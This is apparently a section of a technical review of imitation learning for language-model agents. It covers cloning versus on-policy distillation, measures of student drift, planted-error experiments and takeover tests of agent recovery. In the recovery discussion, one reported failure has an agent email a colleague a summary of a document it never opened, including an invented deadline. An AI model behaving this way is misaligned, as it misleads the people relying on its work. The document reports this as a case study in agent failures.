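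The other task was GSM-8K, which consists of school-level math word problems. The teacher was a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that solved 59.89% of the problems at normal sampling temperature, and the student was a 270-million-parameter model that started at 9.09%. For the noisy condition, Sriraman and colleagues raised the teacher's temperature to 4, at which it often produced random characters and solved none of the problems. Cloning this teacher reduced the student's accuracy to zero, and standard on-policy distillation also failed. The paper is inconsistent about NAIL. In the main text, they write that only NAIL-R remained effective, but in the appendix they report that both versions finished above the student's starting score.

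These experiments show that noise can make cloning fail, but the noise was far more destructive than a competent teacher's occasional mistakes, and none of the tasks involved tools or an environment. The results with the clean GSM-8K teacher may be more relevant to practice. NAIL-F and one form of standard distillation reached about 40%, and every method that used the student's own responses did much better than cloning. With so little noise, cloning more likely did worse because the student was too small to copy its teacher.

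### Students that cannot copy their teacher

A student may be unable to represent its teacher because it has fewer parameters or less information. For example, it may have to predict the teacher's actions from recordings that leave out the teacher's hidden reasoning.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can compound again in such cases. If the best available student has a squared Hellinger distance of $m$ from the teacher, minimizing log loss over $T$ steps can select a student at a distance of about $mT$, even with unlimited recordings. The gap in success rate between student and teacher is at most the square root of this distance. With $m = 0.0001$, the best student is within 1 percentage point of the teacher, but over 100 steps the guarantee for the cloned student weakens to about 10 points,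 ignoring constants.

This can happen because log loss heavily penalizes a student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher did. A student that matches the teacher in nearly every run but practically rules out one rare action can have a worse log loss than a student that is mediocre everywhere. If the developer has the teacher's token probabilities, they can limit this penalty by mixing a small share of them into the student's probabilities when computing the loss, though this doesn't remove the factor of $T$.

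Rohatgi and colleagues show that the same factor affects any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, even Forward, an interactive forerunner of DAgger. A different estimator avoids the factor in principle but requires an optimization that is impractical for large models. Their worst-case example for step-by-step methods has an unavoidable error of only $2^{-T}$, so it is unclear how much the result matters in practice.

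Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested the realizability condition on language models in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They made teachers by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, then trained students from the same base model, so the students could certainly represent their teachers. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of math problems, cloned students matched their teachers, and on-policy distillation was no more accurate or faster. When they instead used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the GSM-8K teacher, which solves over 95% of the problems, the cloned student fell well short of it. The new teacher was also stronger and had a different style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of representability.

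The result conflicts with part of the motivation for NAIL. Sriraman and colleagues cite reports that on-policy distillation beats cloning even when the teacher is a model with the same architecture as the student, trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tested that case and found no advantage for on-policy distillation. Noise in the teacher might explain the difference, but neither group tested this.

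An unsuitable teacher can also make imitation harder on a single-step task. Suppose the teacher nearly always solves a problem by a shortcut the student cannot follow, and only 1 in 100 of its solutions uses a longer method that the student could learn. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can then grow a hundredfold. Enough demonstrations would still work, but choosing a teacher whose usual method the student can follow is probably more efficient.

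A student model may reproduce most of its teacher's results even if it cannot reproduce its teacher's style. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The models' distributions of response length alone differed by 30% in total variation distance, but their scores on the AIME math competitions differed by only 5.5 points.

Corrections can help a limited student by giving it something easier to learn. Foster and colleagues construct a two-turn task in which the teacher's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a simple second action can make up for any first one. A cloned student has to learn the pattern, while a student trained with DAgger can ignore it and learn the second action instead. In the yamllint example, learning to leave an unhelpful file may similarly be easier than learning to always choose the right one.

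But labels on the student's own states do not necessarily make up for a lack of capacity. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to imitate a teacher with 64 units per layer in four simple control tasks. Cloning and DAgger both did well when the student was as wide as the teacher, and both got worse as it shrank, down to a width of 2. Their own method, OVI, degraded much less. Like DAgger, it queries the teacher in the student's states, but the student only has to represent how good each action is, not reproduce the teacher's choice among equally good ones. They prove that, under this weaker requirement, no method can guarantee efficient learning from recordings alone. Nobody has shown that OVI works for language-model agents.

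### More demonstrations or corrections

A developer can check most of the conditions before collecting teacher corrections. Often only some of the conditions will hold, and no single one settles whether imitation alone should be enough.

| What to check | More demonstrations will probably do | Corrections are probably worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student | Same model family, similar size, same information | Much larger teacher, or one with information the student lacks |
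| Teacher's mistakes | Much rarer than one per run, or repaired in the recording | About one per run or more, and they spoil what follows |
| Goal | Match the teacher as recorded | Do better than the recorded teacher |
| Held-out log loss | Still falling as recordings are added, with success rising too | Low and flat, while the student still fails in its own runs |
| Student's typical mistakes | Impossible to undo, so it must avoid them | Easy for the teacher to undo, but the student doesn't |
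| Success as recordings double | Keeps moving toward the teacher's | Levels off well below the teacher's |

The last row deserves the most weight because it tests the conditions together on the actual task. A developer can train on a quarter of the recordings, then half, then all of them, and run each student on the same tasks. If a student trained on 1,000 runs is 20 points below its teacher, the bound for a deterministic teacher suggests a gap of about 10 points with 2,000 runs, and the bound for a random teacher suggests about 14. These figures follow trends in upper bounds, so real gaps may not match them closely. But if the gap hardly changes when the data doubles, adding more of the same recordings is unlikely to close it. A larger student or a teacher more similar to the student is then worth trying alongside corrections, since a student that is too small may fail with any of these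 training methods.

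## Measuring how far a cloned agent drifts from its teacher

Success falls on longer tasks even when the error rate per step is constant, so a developer who suspects covariate shift has to examine the runs themselves. Researchers have compared the student's histories with the teacher's, and have compared the two models' token probabilities in states the student reached. They have also inserted errors into a model's history to see how its later accuracy changes.

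### Distance between histories

Lauffer and colleagues measured how far two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, drifted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher that both had learned to imitate. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Choose 10 SWE-smith tasks at random and collect 50 rollouts from each model at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps randomness in the responses low.
2. At every turn, convert the whole history so far into a vector of 4,096 numbers with an embedding model, which places similar texts close together.
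3. For each turn, form groups of 10 student vectors and groups of 10 teacher vectors, and fit a Gaussian distribution to each group.
4. Compute the Fréchet distance between every student group and every teacher group, and take the average.

If the student's Gaussian has mean $\mu_S$ and covariance $\Sigma_S$, and the teacher's has $\mu_T$ and $\Sigma_T$, the distance in its usual squared form is

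$$F = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_T - 2\,(\Sigma_S \Sigma_T)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the average histories. It is large if, by turn 20, most student runs are still reading files while the teacher's runs are editing them. The trace term compares how the runs spread around their averages, and in one dimension it equals $(\sigma_S - \sigma_T)^2$. It grows if the student's runs scatter over several files while the teacher's all go to the same one.

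For both students, the distance fell until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept rising after that. The KL divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, followed a similar trend. The early dip may occur because both models begin by listing and searching the same repository, which fills their histories with the same text.

Two groups of runs from the same model will never have exactly the same average, so the distance needs a baseline. With groups of 10, sampling error alone adds about $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_S)/10 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T)/10$ to the first term. Lauffer and colleagues split the teacher's runs at random and compared the parts. The distance between the parts stayed very low throughout, so ordinary variation in the teacher's behavior cannot explain the rise. If a student's runs vary more than the teacher's, the student would have a higher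 baseline, which a developer can measure by splitting the student's runs the same way.

The late turns are harder to interpret because runs end at different times. At turn 40, the remaining student runs may mostly be stuck in loops, while the remaining teacher runs may mostly be on the hardest tasks. Some of the measured distance between student and teacher would then come from comparing different tasks. Comparing runs on the same task, and reporting how many runs remain at each turn, would reduce this problem.

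The measure is also poor at detecting recovery, because a corrected mistake stays in the history and therefore in the embedding. To see whether agents return to the teacher's path, a developer could embed only the last few turns, or only the current changes to the code. Both students had already been trained by cloning, so the experiment shows that a growing gap remained after cloning, but not how much of the original gap cloning removed.

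### Disagreement in the student's states

The histories of two models can differ even if the models would act identically from any given point. A more direct test is to put the teacher in the student's position and ask how differently it would continue. Li and colleagues did this with the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a context $c$, meaning all the text before the next token, it is

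$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid c)}{\pi^*(v \mid c)}$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi^*$ the teacher. It is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. The name "reverse" refers to the weights in the sum, which are the student's probabilities. Forward KL uses the teacher's, and cloning minimizes forward KL in the teacher's states.

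Suppose the next token determines which file to open. The teacher chooses `config.py` with probability 0.99 and `linter.py` with probability 0.01, while the student gives each 0.5. The reverse KL is 1.61 and the forward KL is 0.64. If the teacher and student swapped probabilities, the two KL values would swap too. Reverse KL is therefore high mainly when a student often does things its teacher would rarely do, and it is much lower when a student has dropped one of its teacher's usual approaches.

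Li and colleagues ran a 4-billion-parameter student once on each of 100 SWE-Gym tasks, at a temperature of 0.7. They compared its token probabilities with those of its teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model, in the contexts the student had visited, and averaged the divergence over all tokens. This takes little compute because the teacher only has to process the transcripts. But the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for every token, which providers of closed models generally don't offer. The simple version of the method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

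The average fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 with the first batches of cloning data, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued on more data. Li and colleagues interpret the rebound as covariate shift.

Overfitting could produce the same curve, because a student that becomes overconfident with further training will disagree more with its teacher everywhere, including in the teacher's own states. Computing the same average on held-out teacher runs would test this. If the average rises there too, the student's states are not the main problem. Students that trained partly on states they had reached themselves stayed near 0.10, which favors covariate shift as the explanation. But they also received freshly collected runs at each round, which by itself would reduce overfitting.

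Averaging divergence over tokens can obscure disagreement on the decisions that matter. In the example above, the choice of file has a divergence of 1.61. If it is one token in a 200-token response and the models agree on the rest, it adds only 0.008 to the average. Reporting the divergence separately for tokens that name a tool, a file or a command would help.

### When low divergence is a bad sign

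A student model can be stuck and still show low divergence from its teacher. In *TurnOPD*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked reverse KL turn by turn on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played as a text game. Successful runs often had higher divergence than failed ones, especially at later turns, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

They attribute this to repetition. Failed runs tend to fall into loops, and once a transcript contains the same action several times, both models predict that it will come again. Their argument treats each model's next-token distribution as a mixture. A share $\lambda$ of the probability is forced by the context and is the same for both models, and the rest reflects what each model would choose freely. It follows that

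$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) \le (1-\lambda)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{free}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{free}}$ is the divergence between the free parts. If repetition forces 90% of the probability, at most a tenth of the underlying disagreement is visible.

After taking over in the yamllint run, Claude used its first two turns to read the next two blocks of `config.py`, as the student would probably have done. Reverse KL on those turns would likely have been low, even though the student was stuck in a loop and Claude was about to find the bug.

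The effect depends on the task. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement on questions that require several web searches, failed runs did have higher divergence, but mostly in the early turns. *SOD* (2026) reports that disagreement between student and teacher accelerates as failed tool calls accumulate. Averaging over a whole run would mix these patterns, so it is better to plot divergence by turn, with separate curves for passed and failed runs. The plot should also show how many runs remain at each turn. On ALFWorld, only about a fifth of runs were still going in the last third of the turns that Zhou and colleagues considered reliable.

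Divergence values also depend on the choice of teacher, so 0.10 from one teacher can't be compared with 0.10 from another. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026), two teachers scored the same rollouts from a small math model. Perplexity was 22% higher under the teacher from a different model family.

### Drift is not the same as harm

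Fréchet distance and reverse KL both increase even when the student departs from the teacher harmlessly, for example by starting with the project's tests when the teacher never does. The two histories then differ from the first turn. Reverse KL is high wherever the student makes a choice the teacher would rarely make, even a good one. Sinha and colleagues note that complex tasks often have several correct plans, so even a model given a plan could deviate from it and still be right.

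Li and colleagues' results show that divergence from the teacher and task success can be only loosely connected. The cloned student's divergence rose by about a quarter, while its success rate on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks fell from a peak of 20% to 19%. Two students trained on different mixtures of their own and the teacher's turns both ended with a divergence near 0.10, but one solved 27.3% of the full benchmark and the other 24.5%.

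So neither measure should be used as a target on its own. A developer can make them more informative by measuring the distance separately for the student's passing and failing runs on the same task. If passing runs are just as far from the teacher as failing ones, the distance probably reflects style or harmless differences in approach. A second competent model is also a useful baseline. Two groups of Claude's runs are naturally close to each other, but another strong model that solves the same tasks might be as far from Claude as the student is.

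### Planting errors in the history

Experimenters can test whether mistakes cause further mistakes by inserting wrong answers into a model's history. Sinha and colleagues did this with the running-sum task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 common words. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to the total and reports the new total. The researchers replaced its previous answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

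An answer counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the history gives 40 where the true total is 57, and the next word is worth 5, the correct answer is 45, so an error planted in the history does not automatically make the next answer wrong.

Let $A_t(e)$ be the accuracy at turn $t$ when a share $e$ of earlier answers is wrong. The decline has two parts:

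$$A_1 - A_{100}(e) = \underbrace{A_1 - A_{100}(0)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(e)}_{\text{self-conditioning}}$$

Any decline in performance with an error-free history must come from the length of the context. When the history contains errors, performance can decline further because the model's past mistakes make new ones more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

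Both effects appeared in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models handled length better. With an error-free history, models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100. But they still showed self-conditioning, with accuracy falling as the share of planted errors rose. This may be because larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including a pattern of wrong answers.

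Qwen3's thinking models, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may push a model toward the right answer more than toward the likely continuation, or that earlier turns may influence the models less because the chat format removes their past reasoning. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their previous answers.

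Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not prevent the decline in accuracy. This version of the experiment is also harder to run, because the history has to include reasoning for every turn. If the experimenter changes only the final answer, the reasoning contradicts it, and the model may be reacting to the contradiction. Sinha and colleagues instead used a program to generate flawed reasoning, and Gemma 3's accuracy still declined. Agent experiments have the same difficulty, because a planted action has to fit both the reasoning before it and the observation after it.

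Instructions to recheck earlier work helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled its context sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. The instructions made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

It is less certain how often self-conditioning causes failures in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed a published collection of annotated agent failures and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld. They selected cases whose annotations described an agent repeating its mistakes. Without a version of each run that lacks the first mistake, nobody can tell whether that mistake caused the later ones or the task was too hard for the agent.

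### Follow-up experiments in 2026

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the non-thinking Qwen3 8B a ledger to process, with a counter that goes up by one at each step. When Serval didn't alter the counter, the model made no counting error in 8,000 steps. When Serval made the counter 10 too high at about step 100, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. With a reminder of the true count before every later message, the model corrected the counter within two steps in all 20 runs.

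This kind of harm differs from the one in the running-sum experiment. The model kept adding one correctly, so by Sinha and colleagues' scoring it made no further mistakes, even though every later line was wrong. Experiments on agents should record both how often new errors occur and how long old ones persist.

The same study offers weak evidence that long runs cause errors even without earlier mistakes. The model also had to recognize ledger entries it had already seen. Counting only steps with an error-free history, Serval found 3 recognition errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it. The error counts are small, and later steps also involved entries seen longer ago, so run length may not be the cause.

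Errors in an agent's history may even be useful if the history also includes the agent's repair. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of other types. But the comparison did not use planted errors, so the gap could arise because some kinds of error are easier to fix than others, and agents would tend to recover from those both times.

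### Shortening or cleaning the history

If past errors in the context cause new ones, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a sliding window that showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns. The model stayed accurate for longer with shorter windows. A sliding window is ideal for the running-sum task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. A coding agent with the same window could lose an error message from turn 4 that it needs to understand what it sees at turn 30.

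Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, give an example of how much removing context can hurt a model's performance. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight thinking model, compute an MD5 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. With one provider, 34 runs produced a hash, of which 21 were correct, and another 71 runs never produced one. If each call were 99% accurate and any error ruined the result, only about 14% of runs would succeed. When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, the success rate fell sharply. The model also failed when they moved the same reasoning into the visible part of its messages, so the format may matter as much as the information.

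Deleting a failed action from the context can also lead an agent to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters after a tool call had failed. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. About 83% of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context, regardless of what the error message said. Yet deleting the attempt and trying again produced the most repeats of any method, because this restored the context that had led to the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. These figures probably don't apply to larger models, which may make better use of error messages.

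When an agent uses tools, a mistake can change the environment as well as the transcript. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out that the self-conditioning experiments had no environment. They saved 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning task, edited the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. When the edited history showed the correct value but the plan still contained the wrong one, the models got 44% of the next few entries right, compared with 50% when the history was left alone. With a truthful note about the error, they got 66% right, compared with 51% with a note of the same length that had no useful content.

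In another experiment, after an agent had written to a database, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether the history contained a success or failure message and whether the data was actually in the database. Compared with a failure message, a success message raised task success from 38% to 49% when the data was there, but lowered it from 45% to 28% when the data was missing.

To test self-conditioning in a coding agent, a developer needs an environment that matches each history. A developer who removes a bad change to `config.py` from the transcript also has to restore the file to its earlier version. Otherwise the test measures how the agent responds to a transcript that doesn't match its files, and the error-free history is no longer a fair baseline.

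## Testing whether agents recover from their own mistakes

The simplest way to get an environment that matches a mistake in the agent's history is to let the agent make the mistake itself, record the run, and later replay it to just after the mistake. The developer then returns control to the agent and measures how often it still finishes the task. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a large takeover test of this kind in *CUA-Recovery* on computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and in some cases a command line.

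### How a takeover test works

1. Run the agent on tasks that have a verifier, and keep the runs that fail.
2. Find the root cause, meaning the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task was still solvable.
3. Repair any unrelated mistakes before that action, so that the history contains a single error.
4. Restore the starting snapshot, replay the root cause and the next $d$ steps, and check that the environment matches the recording. The number $d$ is the takeover depth.
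5. Give the agent the task and the history, without any warning, and let it continue.
6. Repeat this several times and count how often the agent completes the task.

Suppose a coding agent wrongly edits `linter.py` at turn 12 and never reverts the edit. At a depth of 5, the agent takes over after turn 17, with the bad edit still in place and five more turns of work done since. Merely opening `linter.py` would not count as a root cause if the agent later found `config.py`.

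Finding the root cause of a failure is usually the hardest step, and Hu and colleagues made it easier by building tasks for which they knew the right value at every step. They joined short tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark set on a simulated office worker's computer, into longer workflows, and had a program execute each workflow correctly. They then compared failed runs with the correct ones to find where they went wrong, and human annotators checked the results.

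Without such a reference, a person or a model has to read the failed runs. *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentErrorBench, a set of annotated failures from ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop. The annotations separate errors of memory, reflection, planning, action and system operation. The paper's debugging tool, AgentDebug, which gave the conference version its title, looks for the root cause of a failure and gives the agent corrective feedback. On AgentErrorBench, its all-correct accuracy was 24% higher than that of the best alternative. Labeled failures like these help with step 2, but a takeover test also needs environments that can replay them.

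### Six agents and their own failures

Hu and colleagues collected 619 failed runs from six agents on 100 tasks and cut them at depths from 0 to 25, which gave 2,250 states. Each agent then continued from the states in its own failed runs for up to 100 more steps. Error awareness is the share of these continuations in which the agent mentions a problem with the earlier work in its reasoning. Pass@3 is the share of states from which at least one of three runs completes the whole task.

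The table gives error awareness first and Pass@3 second, both in percent, for four of the agents.

| Depth | States, all agents | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 | EvoCUA-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 602 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 13.9 / 11.6 | 24.7 / 6.4 |
| 5 | 443 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 28.3 / 6.1 |
| 10 | 373 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 30.3 / 4.4 |
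| 15 | 328 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 30.4 / 3.7 |
| 20 | 273 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 32.7 / 4.6 |
| 25 | 231 | 21.0 / 18.9 | 27.3 / 0.0 | 15.0 / 9.1 | 21.8 / 2.3 |

No agent fully recovered from more than 25.5% of the states at any depth, and awareness of errors never exceeded 44.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 completed none of the tasks at the depth where it noticed the most errors.

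An agent's success rate from a clean start poorly predicted how often it noticed its own mistakes. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the original MyPCBench tasks within three tries, but noticed only 7.8% to 18.5% of the errors in its failed runs. OpenCUA-72B solved 5.1% of the tasks and noticed 14.1% to 26.1% of its errors. The comparison is partly unfair to Kimi-K3 because each agent continued from its own mistakes. A strong agent avoids or repairs most of the obvious ones, so those left in its failed runs are probably subtler.

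Many of the errors were hard to see. Planning and perception errors accounted for 57.3% of root causes, while execution errors, such as a misplaced click, accounted for 19.1%. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order but failed to open the order history at step 3. It carried on, and the error became obvious only at step 43, when the agent reported that it had finished. The median delay between a root cause and the first explicit sign of it was 17 steps. In 60% of the failures where a sign appeared, the first one came at the last step of the run.

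The test's design also keeps awareness low. Hu and colleagues left out takeover points that came after the error had become explicit, so the agents mostly started before there was much to notice. A model judged awareness from the agent's first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover, so an agent that discovered the problem ten steps later counted as unaware.

### Noticing an error and repairing it

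Agents often noticed an error and still failed. In many runs, the agent left the wrong data in place, or corrected it in one application but not in the others that had copied it. Averaged over the six agents, the verifier accepted 15.6% of the runs in which the agent had noticed the error and 12.2% of the rest. The second group includes runs in which the agent noticed the error late, so the small gap doesn't prove that noticing is nearly useless.

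These percentages are not comparable with Pass@3. For one agent, the verifier accepted 34.7% of aware runs and 31.1% of unaware runs, both higher than any Pass@3 score in the study. That would be impossible if the verifier and Pass@3 measured the same kind of success, because an agent can't succeed less often in three tries than in one. Part of the discrepancy may come from the language model that graded the runs for Pass@3, which was stricter than people. On a sample of 80 tasks, it passed 18.8% and human judges passed 25.0%. One passage in the appendix also describes Pass@3 as success in all three runs, which would explain the discrepancy but contradicts the definition elsewhere in the paper.

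Between depths 20 and 25, awareness rose for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 while Pass@3 fell. Hu and colleagues suggest that an error becomes easier to notice as it spreads, but harder to trace and repair. If an agent copies a wrong total into a spreadsheet and then into an email, it has two chances to notice the error but must correct it in both places. The agents also kept only their 20 most recent screenshots, so at depth 25 they could no longer see the original mistake and had to work backwards from its effects.

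This is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. Awareness fell over the same interval for Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B. Pass@3 peaked at depth 20 for all three commercial models in the table, so recovery did not decline steadily with depth. The samples are also small. The paper's cost tables list only 69 takeovers by GPT 5.5 across all six depths, 139 by Claude Opus 4.8 and 175 by Kimi-K3. With about a dozen states per depth, a single additional success or failure changes GPT 5.5's score by about nine points, which is more than its drop from 25.5% to 18.9%.

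The set of failures also differs at each depth, because a run can supply a state at depth 25 only if its error stayed hidden that long. A developer could avoid this by using only failures that supply a state at every depth. To test the explanation about screenshots, the developer could keep the depth fixed and vary the number of screenshots the agent sees.

Some of the states may be impossible to recover from. In one failed run, GPT 5.5 emailed a colleague a summary of a document it had never opened, including an invented deadline. In another, EvoCUA-32B counted nine award categories instead of ten and ordered nine trophies. Hu and colleagues required each task to be solvable before the root cause, but it may no longer have been solvable at the takeover point. In terms of the recoverability parameter $\mu$, even a perfect teacher taking over after such a mistake would do much worse than if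 the mistake had not been made. A developer can estimate how many states are still repairable by telling a strong agent exactly what went wrong and letting it try to recover.

### Other agents' failures and staged errors

Recovery rates were higher in an earlier takeover test with shorter tasks. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,216 cases from failed runs of 12 agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, with depths of 0, 1, 3 and 5. OpenCUA-32B's success rate fell from 45.5% at depth 0 to 25.9% at depth 5. Qwen3-VL-Plus noticed the error in 65.4% of cases, the highest rate of any agent. The paper describes depth 0 both as the moment just after the mistake and as a history with no mistake in it, so the early part of the decline could come from the mistake itself or from taking over later.

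Bu and colleagues also found that agents that notice errors about equally often can recover at very different rates. GPT 5.1 noticed 33.9% of errors on its own and 34.6% when a separate 7B model, Jedi, worked out where to click, but its success rate at depth 0 rose from 23.4% to 55.8% with Jedi. An agent that fails a takeover test may therefore know what to do but be unable to carry it out.

Some tests start agents from another model's failure. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which agents take over terminal tasks that GPT-4o mini had already failed. Average success was 26.3% on the ordinary benchmark and 11.2% in recovery. The difference probably overstates the effect of inheriting a failure, because tasks that GPT-4o mini fails are likely to be harder than average. The change in ranking is more informative. GPT-5 scored 20.2% from a clean start, compared with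 34.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet, but came first in recovery, while Claude came third. Agents did worst when they could see every earlier command, but starting in the damaged environment with no history also lowered success.

A developer can avoid selecting hard tasks by starting from successful runs. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) replayed an agent's own successful actions several times to check that they reliably completed the task. They then stopped a replay partway, pushed the agent off course, and let it act. They counted a recovery only if the agent restored the earlier state closely enough that replaying the remaining actions still completed the task.

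Agents rarely restored the earlier state unless told to, and EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time. Telling the agents to restore it raised the rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points, so they had some ability to recover that they did not use unprompted. But the criterion is harsh on agents that were not told to go back, since they may finish the task another way and still count as failures. The errors were also staged, so they may differ from the mistakes agents make on their own.

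Bang and colleagues found that the instruction helped agents trained specifically for computer use less than it helped general agents. They suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken recovery, but the two kinds of agents have different base models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

### Failed edits in coding agents

*SWE-agent* (2024) introduced a set of commands that let a language model search and edit a repository, and reported how often the model recovered from failed edits. With GPT-4 Turbo, which was prompted rather than trained to imitate a teacher on the task, 51.7% of 2,294 runs contained at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failed edit.

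It's tempting to conclude that the failure made the agent worse, but the same numbers can arise without any such effect. Suppose 9.5% of edits are beyond the agent however often it tries, and it fails 14% of its first attempts at the rest. Then 22.2% of first attempts fail, and 57% of those edits eventually succeed:

$$\frac{0.905 \times 0.14}{0.095 + 0.905 \times 0.14} \approx 0.57$$

The first failure in this example merely shows that the edit is more likely to be a hard one.

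The paper's experiment with the editor is stronger evidence that early errors cause later problems. The editor rejected any change that introduced a serious syntax error, so the agent never had to work on a broken file. Without this check, the share of issues solved fell from 18% to 15%. A model classified 23.4% of failed runs in a smaller set of tasks as cascades of failed edits.

Coding agents repair most of their visible errors. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) covers about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs by eight models. Passing and failing runs had fairly similar error counts, averaging 2.09 and 2.71, but agents recovered from 95.0% of errors in passing runs and 73.5% in failing ones. Part of this gap exists by definition, because an error that ends a run also makes it fail.

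These rates are much higher than those of Hu and colleagues because the two studies count different errors. Snorkel AI counted errors such as unknown options and missing permissions, which usually come with a message that identifies the problem, whereas a wrong assumption about which file contains a bug produces no message. Hu and colleagues also counted only errors that the agent left uncorrected in failed runs, so their sample excludes mistakes the agent had already repaired. Measuring how often an agent recovers from mistakes in general requires a sample of all its mistakes, including those in successful runs.

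### Repetitive loops

When an action fails, agents often try the same thing again. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a coding agent that tried to edit one file 183 times without success, until it ran out of budget. *VitaBench* (2025) examined Claude Opus 4.1's failures on simulated everyday services and found that the model usually responded to a tool failure by repeating the attempt. In Gumaan's experiments with small models, one agent solved 42% of its tasks, and 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated one that had already failed in the same run.

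The closest comparison of a cloned student with its teacher comes from *SWE-smith* (2025), which introduced a dataset of synthetic bugs. Its 32B student learned from 5,016 successful runs, mostly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for Claude. More than 25% of the student's runs contained at least ten repetitive actions in a row, while fewer than 4% of Claude's did. Most of the longest sequences consisted of reading one part of a file after another. Student runs with a sequence of ten repetitive actions failed 89% of the time.

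The loops may be a symptom of the student being lost rather than the reason it fails. Simple changes to the harness reduced the repetition but did not seem to increase the number of bugs solved. The student also always chose its most likely token, which encourages repetition, and the paper doesn't give the base model's loop rate before cloning. When the student ended a run itself, its submission was correct 60% of the time, close to Claude's 63%. Much of the gap between them therefore came from runs that hit a cost or step limit, which accounted for 53% of the student's failures and were rare for Claude.

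Loop rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies define loops differently. *SWE-smith* ignores a command's arguments, so reading ten different parts of a file counts as repetition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires an identical tool call on at least three consecutive turns, and reports such calls in 12.4% of one unnamed model's runs and 28.9% of another's. In *DeLoop* (2026), a loop is a repeated call that returns the same observation. This is probably the most useful definition for coding agents, because it doesn't count rerunning tests after an edit as a loop if the result is new.

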